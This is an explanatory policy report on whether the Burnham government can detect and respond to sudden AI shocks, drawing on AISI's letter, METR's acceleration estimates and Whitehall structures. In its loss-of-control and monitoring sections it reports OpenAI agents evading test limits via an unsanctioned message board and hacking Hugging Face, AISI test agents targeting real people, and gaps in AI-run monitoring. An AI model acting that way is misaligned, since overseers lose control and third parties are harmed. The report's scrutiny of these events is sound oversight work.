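# Is Andy Burnham's government prepared for an AI shock?

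## What Burnham announced and what being prepared would mean

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026. On 30 November, he told a committee of MPs that artificial intelligence could soon advance faster than people can control it. The same day, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, a plan for an international agreement on AI safety, and several reviews of the government's cyber defences. How far these measures prepare Britain for a sudden disruption depends on the kind of disruption and on what counts as preparation.

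Burnham is an experienced minister but a new prime minister. According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026), he entered Parliament in 2001 and was Chief Secretary to the Treasury, Culture Secretary and Health Secretary between 2007 and 2010. He became Mayor of Greater Manchester in 2017, returned to the Commons in June 2026 and won the Labour leadership the following month.

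The MPs Burnham addressed on 30 November sit on the Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister. It includes the chairs of all the House of Commons select committees, according to the Liaison Committee's *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026). These are cross-party groups of MPs that examine the work of government, so each chair knows one area of policy well.

Much of what Burnham told them came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. AISI tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and advises ministers on the risks. It is well funded for a body of its kind. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's own. But AISI is not a regulator. In the Business, Innovation,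 Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in Britain's arrangements. AISI therefore depends a good deal on what companies agree to show it.

### From the calls to the committee room

On Friday 27 November a cyber-attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The next day Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, two leading frontier AI developers. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress concerned them, and what governments should do. On Sunday Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), warned him in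 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them.

Monday's session was Burnham's first before the Liaison Committee. The chair, Dame Meg Hillier, began with the DWP attack, and Burnham confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He added that he had something significant to say about AI and asked whether to say it then or later. Two questions later, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave him the chance by asking how the government would upgrade the country's defences against AI-enabled attacks and against AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe.

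Burnham answered by reading from the AISI letter. He singled out recursive self-improvement, which means AI building more capable AI, in its full form without human involvement, and said it had come a lot closer in recent months. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, in November than in the previous six months combined. He said he did not want to alarm anybody, and he expected AI to bring very large gains to health research and productivity in the next decade.

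The groundwork for the calls on Saturday, the letter on Sunday and the public warning on Monday had begun earlier. In September, Burnham had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and Byrne's committee had published its own report on 18 November. Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed many of those in the report, and asked whether the AI companies would go along with them. In the exchange reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

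Downing Street set out most of the detail in its statement that afternoon, and Burnham published a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), in the evening. The measures vary widely in how much a prime minister can deliver alone. Burnham could create the AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, on his own authority. He could also order inquiries into the cause of the DWP attack, its lessons for the rest of government, and every department's cyber defences.

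Burnham cannot carry out other measures alone. Parliament would have to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. Other governments would have to agree to the Manchester Compact, the AI safety agreement he wants the G20 to reach during Britain's presidency. AI companies would have to accept his request that they be transparent and his offer to have AISI evaluate their models.

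### The four guardrails

The announcement centred on four principles, which Burnham stated to MPs and Downing Street published in writing the same afternoon. He described them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", and said he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump.

| Guardrail | Burnham to MPs | Downing Street's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Control at every level": AI "does what we want", and people need to "be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene" | AI "does what we want", and people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in" |
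| Transparency about risks | Governments and the public "are informed about the risks", with developers "having to be transparent about what they know and report incidents rapidly" | Governments and the public "are told about the risks"; developers are "open about what they know" and "quick to report incidents" |
| Independent verification | Independent experts are "able to check whether developers are managing the risks effectively" and are "potentially embedded within the AI labs" | Independent experts "can check developers are managing those risks" |
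| AI as a force for good | An "AI for good" principle: maximise the benefit "while closing down the risks"; developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" and keep them from bad ones | The public "can be confident AI is a force for good, not harm", with AI "built for science and medicine" and "kept out of the hands of bad actors" |

Burnham's spoken version broadly matches Downing Street's but is more demanding in a few places. He spoke of developers "having to" be transparent, which sounds like an obligation, while Downing Street described developers who are open, which could equally be a hope. He also raised the possibility of placing outside experts inside the companies, which Downing Street left out. This difference probably matters most in practice, because experts working inside a company can see its unreleased models, while outsiders may have to wait to be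 invited.

The fourth guardrail also changed. Downing Street kept the aim of denying AI to bad actors but dropped the language about concentrating powerful models in the hands of good actors. That language implies that somebody decides who may have the models, a rule that would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Downing Street also added science and medicine as the purposes for which developers should build AI.

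This difference in wording may mean little, since a prime minister answering a question will speak more loosely than an official drafting a statement, and nothing suggests that Downing Street meant to correct him. But other governments and companies will negotiate over this kind of wording. Neither version specifies what counts as an incident, who appoints the independent experts, or what happens to a developer that fails their checks.

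### Four kinds of AI shock

An AI shock is a sudden, large disruption that AI causes. The term covers events that have little in common except their origin.

The most familiar kind of AI shock is a cyber-attack, or a wave of them, in which attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster or in more places than they otherwise could. Each attack damages a particular system with a particular owner. Governments have long experience of isolating the affected system, protecting the data, keeping essential functions going and then restoring the rest.

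A capability jump is a different kind of shock, in which a company trains a model that turns out to be far more able than anyone expected, perhaps because earlier models did much of the work of building it. This can happen without causing any damage. No victim reports it to the NCSC, and the company's employees are the first to know about it. A government then needs information, staff who can interpret it, and a way to decide what to do before the model is in wide use. Burnham's warning about recursive self-improvement was mainly about this kind of shock.

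In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. Small cases have already occurred. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government about one on 4 September in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In July, several OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This was far from a national emergency, but stopping such a system falls first to the company running it, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the things missing from Britain's arrangements.

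Economic disruption could mean rapid job losses as firms replace staff with AI, or a sharp fall in the value of companies that have invested heavily in it. It would probably unfold over months rather than hours, as a cyber-attack does. The useful tools are benefits, retraining, taxation and the powers of the Treasury and the Bank of England. AISI and the NCSC could do little to help people who lose their jobs.

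Being prepared for one of these shocks does not mean being prepared for the others, mainly because each requires mostly different tools. Being able to take its website offline within the hour does not help a department judge an unreleased model in California. Precautions against one shock can also make another worse. During the DWP attack, regular payments continued, but claimants could not update their details through the online portal or make a new claim. That disruption would matter more than in an ordinary week if it came during a month of mass redundancies, when new claims would be the service people needed most.

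The government might also fail to recognise an AI shock at first. Escaped AI agents must have looked much like any other intruder to Hugging Face's staff. A government that treated a similar event purely as a cyber-attack might spend its first days looking for a criminal gang or a hostile state, when it urgently needed to get the developer to shut the system down. A jump in AI capabilities could first show up as a rise in attacks. The November figures that Burnham quoted are consistent with such a jump, but equally consistent with wider use of existing tools or better reporting.

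### A test of readiness

Four questions help to show whether a government is prepared or only intends to be. They apply to every task, from spotting a sudden advance in AI to paying people who lose their jobs.

1. Is someone responsible for the task?
2. Do they have the power and the money to act?
3. Can they act in time?
4. Has anyone tried the arrangement, in an exercise or in a real event?

Responsibility is the easiest of these to provide, because a prime minister can assign it quickly. Britain already had a Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet and whose post spans the Cabinet Office and the business department. It now has a Cabinet committee as well. It is harder to establish who acts when a problem doesn't clearly belong to any one body, such as a foreign company losing control of an AI system.

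Downing Street said that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. It did not say how the £500 million would be divided between those purposes, so it is hard to judge whether any of them has enough. AISI also has no right to see a model that a company wants to keep to itself, and more funding would not change that.

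How fast a measure needs to work depends on the shock. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which is sensible for a cyber-attack. Timing is more of a concern for a capability jump. In the AISI letter, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), the directors cautioned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. Burnham hopes the Manchester Compact will be signed in November 2027, which would be too late to help with anything that happens in the next eleven months.

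Plans often fail on the last question, because most look adequate until somebody has to use them. The response to the DWP attack counts in the government's favour. Burnham told MPs that officials had put a "well-rehearsed plan" into action and taken services offline as a precaution, and that there was no evidence at that point of stolen personal data. This is his own account, given three days after the attack with the investigation still open, and it covers one department and one kind of shock. Still, it is evidence from a real incident, which a new committee or an unsigned agreement cannot yet provide. Governments also keep some of their exercises secret, so a lack of published trials is a reason for doubt but does not prove that none took place.

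### Commitments and dates

| Date | Commitment | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | Publish the AISI letter | Done the same day |
| 30 November 2026 | Create an AI Cabinet Committee with the Prime Minister in the chair | Announced |
| 30 November 2026 | Investigate the DWP attack, draw lessons from it, and review all departments' cyber defences | Announced, with no published deadline |
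| No date given | Pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with an amendment committing ministers to review whether it should cover government services | Promised |
| 9 December 2026 | Publish the National Cyber Action Plan | Still in the future |
| Before the Miami meeting | AISI to publish details of new international standards for discussion | Promised |
| 14 and 15 December 2026 | G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain receives the presidency | Still in the future |
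| November 2027 | G20 summit, the target for agreeing the Manchester Compact | Still in the future |

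## Getting warning of a sudden advance in AI

A sudden advance in AI would probably start inside a company, which might use the new model for months before releasing it. A prime minister could hear of the advance from AISI, the company's executives or the intelligence agencies.

The clearest warning so far is the four-page AISI letter of 29 November. De Zoete and Burnikell argued that companies already rely heavily on AI to build the next generation of AI, that the methods for controlling it have known limits, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. Many of their figures came from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models.

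### How far AI now builds AI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained the mechanism in its *Technical primer*, published with the letter. AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. On some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this use of AI "AI R&D automation", and reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation. The worry is a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. AISI said it was uncertain how far and how fast this would eventually go, and noted reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

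Burnham told MPs that recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer, which is a fair summary. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), which drew on a Reuters story, overstated this as a finding that recursive self-improvement had "sped up" sharply. By AISI's definition, recursive self-improvement has not happened yet. Partial automation has sped up, but nobody has settled where it ends and full recursive self-improvement begins. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the boundary with routine AI development as an open question.

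OpenAI's main figure is that its agents put in almost six eight-hour days for each day that one of its researchers works, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter. But this only counts how long the agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the total. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) made a similar point in September, when the figure was about half as high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, said that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures.

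OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeed. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after training it). Researchers still have to do whatever the agents cannot, and those tasks may then determine how fast the research moves. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracks lines of code and numbers of experiments, which again mostly measure activity.

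OpenAI's stated plans may be as useful to a government as its measurements. The company said in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, four months after the G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to agree the Manchester Compact.

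Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people only supervising that share. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the estimate on 17 September, and de Zoete and Burnikell used it in their letter ten weeks later. The rise is striking for six months, but the figure measures who directed the work, not how much the work mattered or how much time Anthropic saved by having AI lead it. If Anthropic hands over its easier projects first, the share could rise quickly and then stall. The figure is also Anthropic's own, although the company has promised to let outside evaluators monitor it.

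### Whether AI is improving faster

METR tried to find out whether all this activity produces better AI sooner, which is what a prime minister would most want to know. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

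The public part of this estimate is based mainly on a capability index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways and got figures ranging from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

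When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Either way, "twice as fast" is the pace of one company, not the whole industry, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves problems with clear answers, and that it is unclear how well the result carries over to messier work.

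METR was less sure about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it. On METR's central figures, AI would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 or 1.8 times the old rate. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR had cited no decisive evidence for this, and METR thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

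AISI has also taken its own measurements of AI progress in cyber-security. It found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February, with newer models, in under five, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That raises annual growth from just under threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since February have improved faster still. This is good evidence about one dangerous skill, from a body with no product to sell. It is weaker evidence about skill at AI research, since a model could become much better at breaking into computers without becoming equally good at designing its successor.

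Together, the figures support an acceleration at Anthropic at least, and AI is probably helping to cause it. They do not establish that the feedback loop will keep strengthening. A prime minister could reasonably act on this evidence, as long as nobody presented the factor of two as a settled measurement.

### Limits of the safety methods

The letter's second claim is about whether people could tell if a more capable system was misbehaving. Around 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 of their activity logs, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Human oversight at this scale therefore mostly means trusting other AI systems to choose what people look at. The ratio alone does not show that Anthropic missed anything serious, because most of the alerts may have been trivial.

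AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, gave further reason to doubt that safety tests and AI monitors will reliably catch bad behaviour.

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July is stronger evidence, because the target was real. About 1,200 agents had coordinated for five days and about 700 of them took part in the attack, yet OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. A company's staff may therefore not be the first to know about a loss of control, and a government that relies on companies for warning won't be warned of anything they fail to notice.

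The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a smaller incident that month. It disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents being tested had targeted real people and organisations, and that staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

### Why clear evidence may come late

De Zoete and Burnikell's warning about timing is the most important of the three for a prime minister, and the past year supports it. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025. It published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and the AISI letter followed on 29 November, so about thirteen months passed between the start of the acceleration and the formal warning to Burnham. AISI may well have advised ministers privately in the meantime. The early data would also have been inconclusive, because a change in a trend only becomes clear after enough new data points have accumulated.

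Part of the delay comes from looking only at released models. Companies use their most capable systems internally for months, partly to build the next ones, before anybody outside can test them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) conceded that the results from released models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that appeared in April, and no lasting change of pace. That explanation is much less plausible when unreleased models are included. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quoted, argued that the acceleration is visible only if they are counted.

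If that is right, AISI could test every model on the market thoroughly and still learn of an acceleration late. It needs to see what companies are using in-house and data on how they use it. Measurement is also becoming harder, even for models that anyone can buy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

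The letter contained less early warning than its reception suggested. Anthropic's 26 per cent, METR's estimate and OpenAI's result on research tasks were all public before Burnham received it. AISI gathered the figures, added its own test results and brought them to someone who could act on them. This was valuable because prime ministers rarely read METR's reports, but it would not have helped with an advance that the companies had kept secret.

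### Where the information comes from

The last step of the channel, from AISI to Downing Street, seems to work well. Burnham acted on AISI's letter within a day. The link was even closer under Keir Starmer, because AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung said that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond to it.

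Other parts of the state have found AISI harder to reach. On 7 September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete asking to arrange a meeting urgently, after its July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Ministers also have to pay attention to warnings. Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team, then about to take office, did not see AI as a priority in itself, but that had plainly changed by November.

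The step from the companies to AISI is the weaker one, because the companies choose whether to give AISI access to their models. This arrangement has sometimes worked as intended. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and to Fable, a later Anthropic model, before their release. In ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said that AISI's evaluation of Mythos showed the model could exploit security weaknesses, and that other governments had asked to learn from the work.

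But a company that grants access can also withdraw it. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The US government could also block Britain's access to a model, even if the developer wanted to share it. Manthorpe described the alarm among AI thinkers outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable.

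A company could share one model with AISI and quietly keep a better one for its own researchers. That would be worse for AISI than an open refusal, because it might not know there was another model to ask for. British regulation would not reveal the better model if the company used it only in its own laboratory in California. In an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, and a minister replied that existing rules apply to AI "at the point of use", which in this case would be outside Britain.

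### What companies choose to report

Companies' published reports are another source of warning, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports give some idea of how far a government can rely on them. In a February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but because of other evidence. It judged the report's own argument inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

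Anthropic's August report raised a different problem. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR saw, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company said the effect might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was not false, but "less than two" is more reassuring than "about two", and anyone in government who relied on the public version would have got the wrong impression.

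The distinction matters because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when it needs stronger precautions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company can cross that threshold without announcing it, a government that waits for the announcement may get little warning.

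METR could say this only because it had seen private data, most of which it could not share. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

Byrne wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give MPs the unredacted report, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing a method for faster AI research would make the problem worse. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for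 others to verify METR's work", but did not say whether AISI had seen the missing evidence. If it has, the government is in a much better position than Parliament, but if it has not, Burnham's warning on 30 November rested partly on evidence that nobody in the British state had been able to check.

### What is left if companies withhold information

The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without their developers' permission. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Ministers could use these tests to judge roughly when a dangerous ability was about to become available to everyone. But the results lag months behind what the leading companies have, and further behind if those companies hold models back.

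Intelligence is the only source that does not depend on a developer's consent. MI5, the domestic security service, is the natural body to look for signs that a hostile state or criminal group intends to use a new AI capability against Britain, and its AI Threat Assessment Centre could add most here. MI5 would find it much harder to judge an unreleased model at an American company, because it would have to either collect secrets from a business in an allied country or rely on what American agencies chose to pass on. None of the main figures on AI research in the AISI letter came from intelligence.

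The remaining source of warning is conversations with executives, like the ones Burnham had with Amodei and Hassabis. Executives know things that no report contains. AISI grew out of a meeting in 2023 at which Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised "even" them. A call is quick and costs nothing, but a prime minister cannot check what an executive says on the phone, and executives have commercial reasons to talk up their technology and to play down its dangers.

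### What researchers made of the evidence

The most detailed expert arguments are about METR's report, which came out more than three weeks before the AISI letter and is the source of the letter's estimate of the speed-up. They are therefore relevant to the letter's evidence, but not to its wording.

Several of the researchers thought official assessments were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's own review called an early-warning breach only plausible. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures on AI-led work and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz wrote that full recursive self-improvement was possibly less than a year away on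 a "naive extrapolation", and expected it to go very badly if it came that fast.

Others thought the time for assessment had passed. In September, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was already calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Mowshowitz was impatient with anyone who found METR's result surprising, since people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months.

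Yet well-informed people were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz wrote that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. This supports the pessimists, because the experts underestimated the speed-up. Their errors are also a reason to treat the new forecasts with care. Todd's projection assumes that AI will take over the remaining work as easily as it took over the work it already does, but OpenAI's uneven results suggest that some of the remaining work will be harder to automate.

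The more sceptical readers mostly dispute how much can be concluded from the numbers. Lorica listed the redactions, the restricted access and the wide range of estimates, but still thought the central finding significant. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop at which experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated. It traces the disagreement to their underlying assumptions.

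Governments will have longer to prepare if AI research soon runs short of computing power, good data or human judgement, because automation may then do little more than double the pace of research. Without such a shortage, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most alarming finding in its report, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

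## Organising Downing Street to decide in a crisis

Once a warning reaches Downing Street, somebody has to decide how to respond, possibly overnight and with most of the facts missing. Burnham reorganised the offices around the Prime Minister in his first week, which brought AI policy much closer to him. Four months later he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which is supposed to involve the rest of the government.

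### The Institute for Government's question

The Institute for Government is a London think tank that studies how ministers and the civil service work. On 4 December, its weekly podcast, *Inside Briefing*, ran an episode with Alex Hern of The Economist called *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, about how the Prime Minister, "or anyone else", could prepare for another AI shock. The Institute's article *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* is about what Burnham's government could do to manage the risks.

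"Or anyone else" is a fair qualification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, pointed out in July that just a few companies in the United States and China develop the most advanced AI, and that nobody knows on what terms Britain will have access to it. Burnham can still reorganise his own office, and the Institute had firm views about that long before AI became urgent.

In March 2024 the Institute's Commission on the Centre of Government concluded that No.10 was too weak to direct the government, and that the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, had grown too large and unfocused. It recommended merging the parts that serve the Prime Minister into a single department, and making a senior minister First Secretary of State, responsible for driving the government's priorities. Burnham did much of this within days of taking office. In *He wants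 to be adored*, a podcast about his first week, the Institute said he had taken its advice by "finally" creating an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), and asked how it would work out.

The Commission was writing about government in general, but its argument applies well to emergencies. If the Prime Minister's advisers work in one organisation and the officials who coordinate departments work in another, each group can assume that the other is dealing with a problem. Merging them removes a handover, but many people then spend months learning new jobs and reporting lines, and they would still be learning them if an AI shock came this winter.

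### Who answers for AI

Several senior people now share responsibility for AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the new AI Taskforce, and Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic, chairs it. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says that the Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce is based in the OPMC with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State.

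Narayan therefore leads a unit whose chair can go to the Prime Minister without him. This may work well in ordinary weeks, when there is time to confer. In an emergency, Narayan and Vallance could give Burnham different advice within the same hour, or each could wait for the other to call Burnham.

AISI's position is also a little unclear. It used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham disbanded, as The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* reported. The Cabinet Office said that responsibility for AISI would move to the OPMC. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), a blog post by a firm of business analysts, went further and said that the Taskforce had taken over AISI. The Cabinet Office is the better authority, but its statement doesn't specify who in the OPMC AISI's directors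 answer to.

The answer matters because the Taskforce's published remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. If AISI had to send its warnings through the Taskforce, they would pass through a unit whose main job is to get more people using AI. There is no sign that this has happened, and de Zoete and Burnikell addressed their November letter to Burnham himself.

The break-up of DSIT also removed the department that would most naturally have led the response to an AI emergency. According to Verdantix, DSIT's work went to the business department, the culture department and the OPMC. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported on 22 July that an urgent question from peers about the break-up had put the new government under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science.

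Ministers modelled the AI Taskforce partly on the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, which the Cabinet Office cited as proof that an empowered unit answering to the Prime Minister can achieve extraordinary things. The comparison is only partly convincing. The Vaccines Taskforce had one job, securing vaccines, and its progress was easy to measure in doses, whereas the AI Taskforce has to run a national strategy and spread AI through the public sector. The announcement of its remit gives it no role in an emergency.

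### How a Cabinet committee works

The full Cabinet has more than twenty members and usually meets once a week, so it is a poor place to work through a technical problem. Prime ministers therefore hand most collective decisions to smaller committees of ministers. The Prime Minister, advised by the Cabinet Secretary, decides which committees exist, who sits on and chairs them, and what they cover. Officials and outside experts can attend and brief ministers, but only the ministers make the decisions.

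A committee's decision has the same authority as a decision of the full Cabinet. A minister who argued against it has to support it in public or resign. The members rarely vote. The chair sums up the discussion, and officials record the summary and tell departments what the committee has agreed. Ministers can also settle simpler questions by letter, which officials call a write-round, but colleagues normally get several working days to reply.

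Those letters attract attention because they are often the first sign that a policy is progressing. In September, Liam Byrne wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about regulation the previous week, but had published an article in The Times. He added that the government was examining how its institutions needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This was a reasonable holding position for September, and the new committee gives ministers a place to choose among those interventions.

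A Cabinet committee has no legal powers of its own. Parliament gives most powers to individual secretaries of state, so a committee can agree that the Home Secretary should do something, but the Home Secretary still has to do it and must have the legal power to do it.

The Prime Minister's Office announcement of the AI Cabinet Committee names Burnham as chair but includes no other members or terms of reference. It gives the committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". Governments normally publish the membership and remit of their committees, so both may follow. Narayan and Haigh are obvious candidates for membership. So are John Healey, the Chancellor, who controls the money; Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, who is responsible for MI5 and the police; and Ed Miliband, the Foreign Secretary, who would have to deal with Washington.

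Burnham's decision to chair the committee himself matters because busy ministers usually attend the Prime Minister's meetings, while they tend to send a deputy to a colleague's. He can also settle disputes. When another minister chairs a committee, the losing side can try to take the dispute to the full Cabinet or privately to the Prime Minister, but there is little point in doing so if he has just ruled against them in the meeting. However, a committee that only Burnham can chair will meet only when he is free, and Downing Street has not named a deputy chair.

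### How COBR differs

In an emergency, ministers would normally use COBR, which newspapers often call Cobra. The name is short for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, the secure rooms in Whitehall where ministers and officials run the response to events such as terrorist attacks, floods and epidemics. COBR has no fixed membership, although people speak of it as a committee. Officials call in whoever the emergency requires.

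| | AI Cabinet Committee | COBR |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Agree policy and settle disputes between departments | Coordinate the response to an emergency |
| Timing | Meets when the chair calls a meeting, usually with papers in advance | Can meet within hours, at any time of day |
| Attendance | Ministers whom the Prime Minister appoints, with officials advising | Whichever ministers, officials, police, military officers and experts the event requires |
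| Chair | Burnham | The minister leading the response, or the Prime Minister in the gravest cases |
| Main weakness in an AI shock | Too slow for the first night | Starts only when somebody recognises an emergency |

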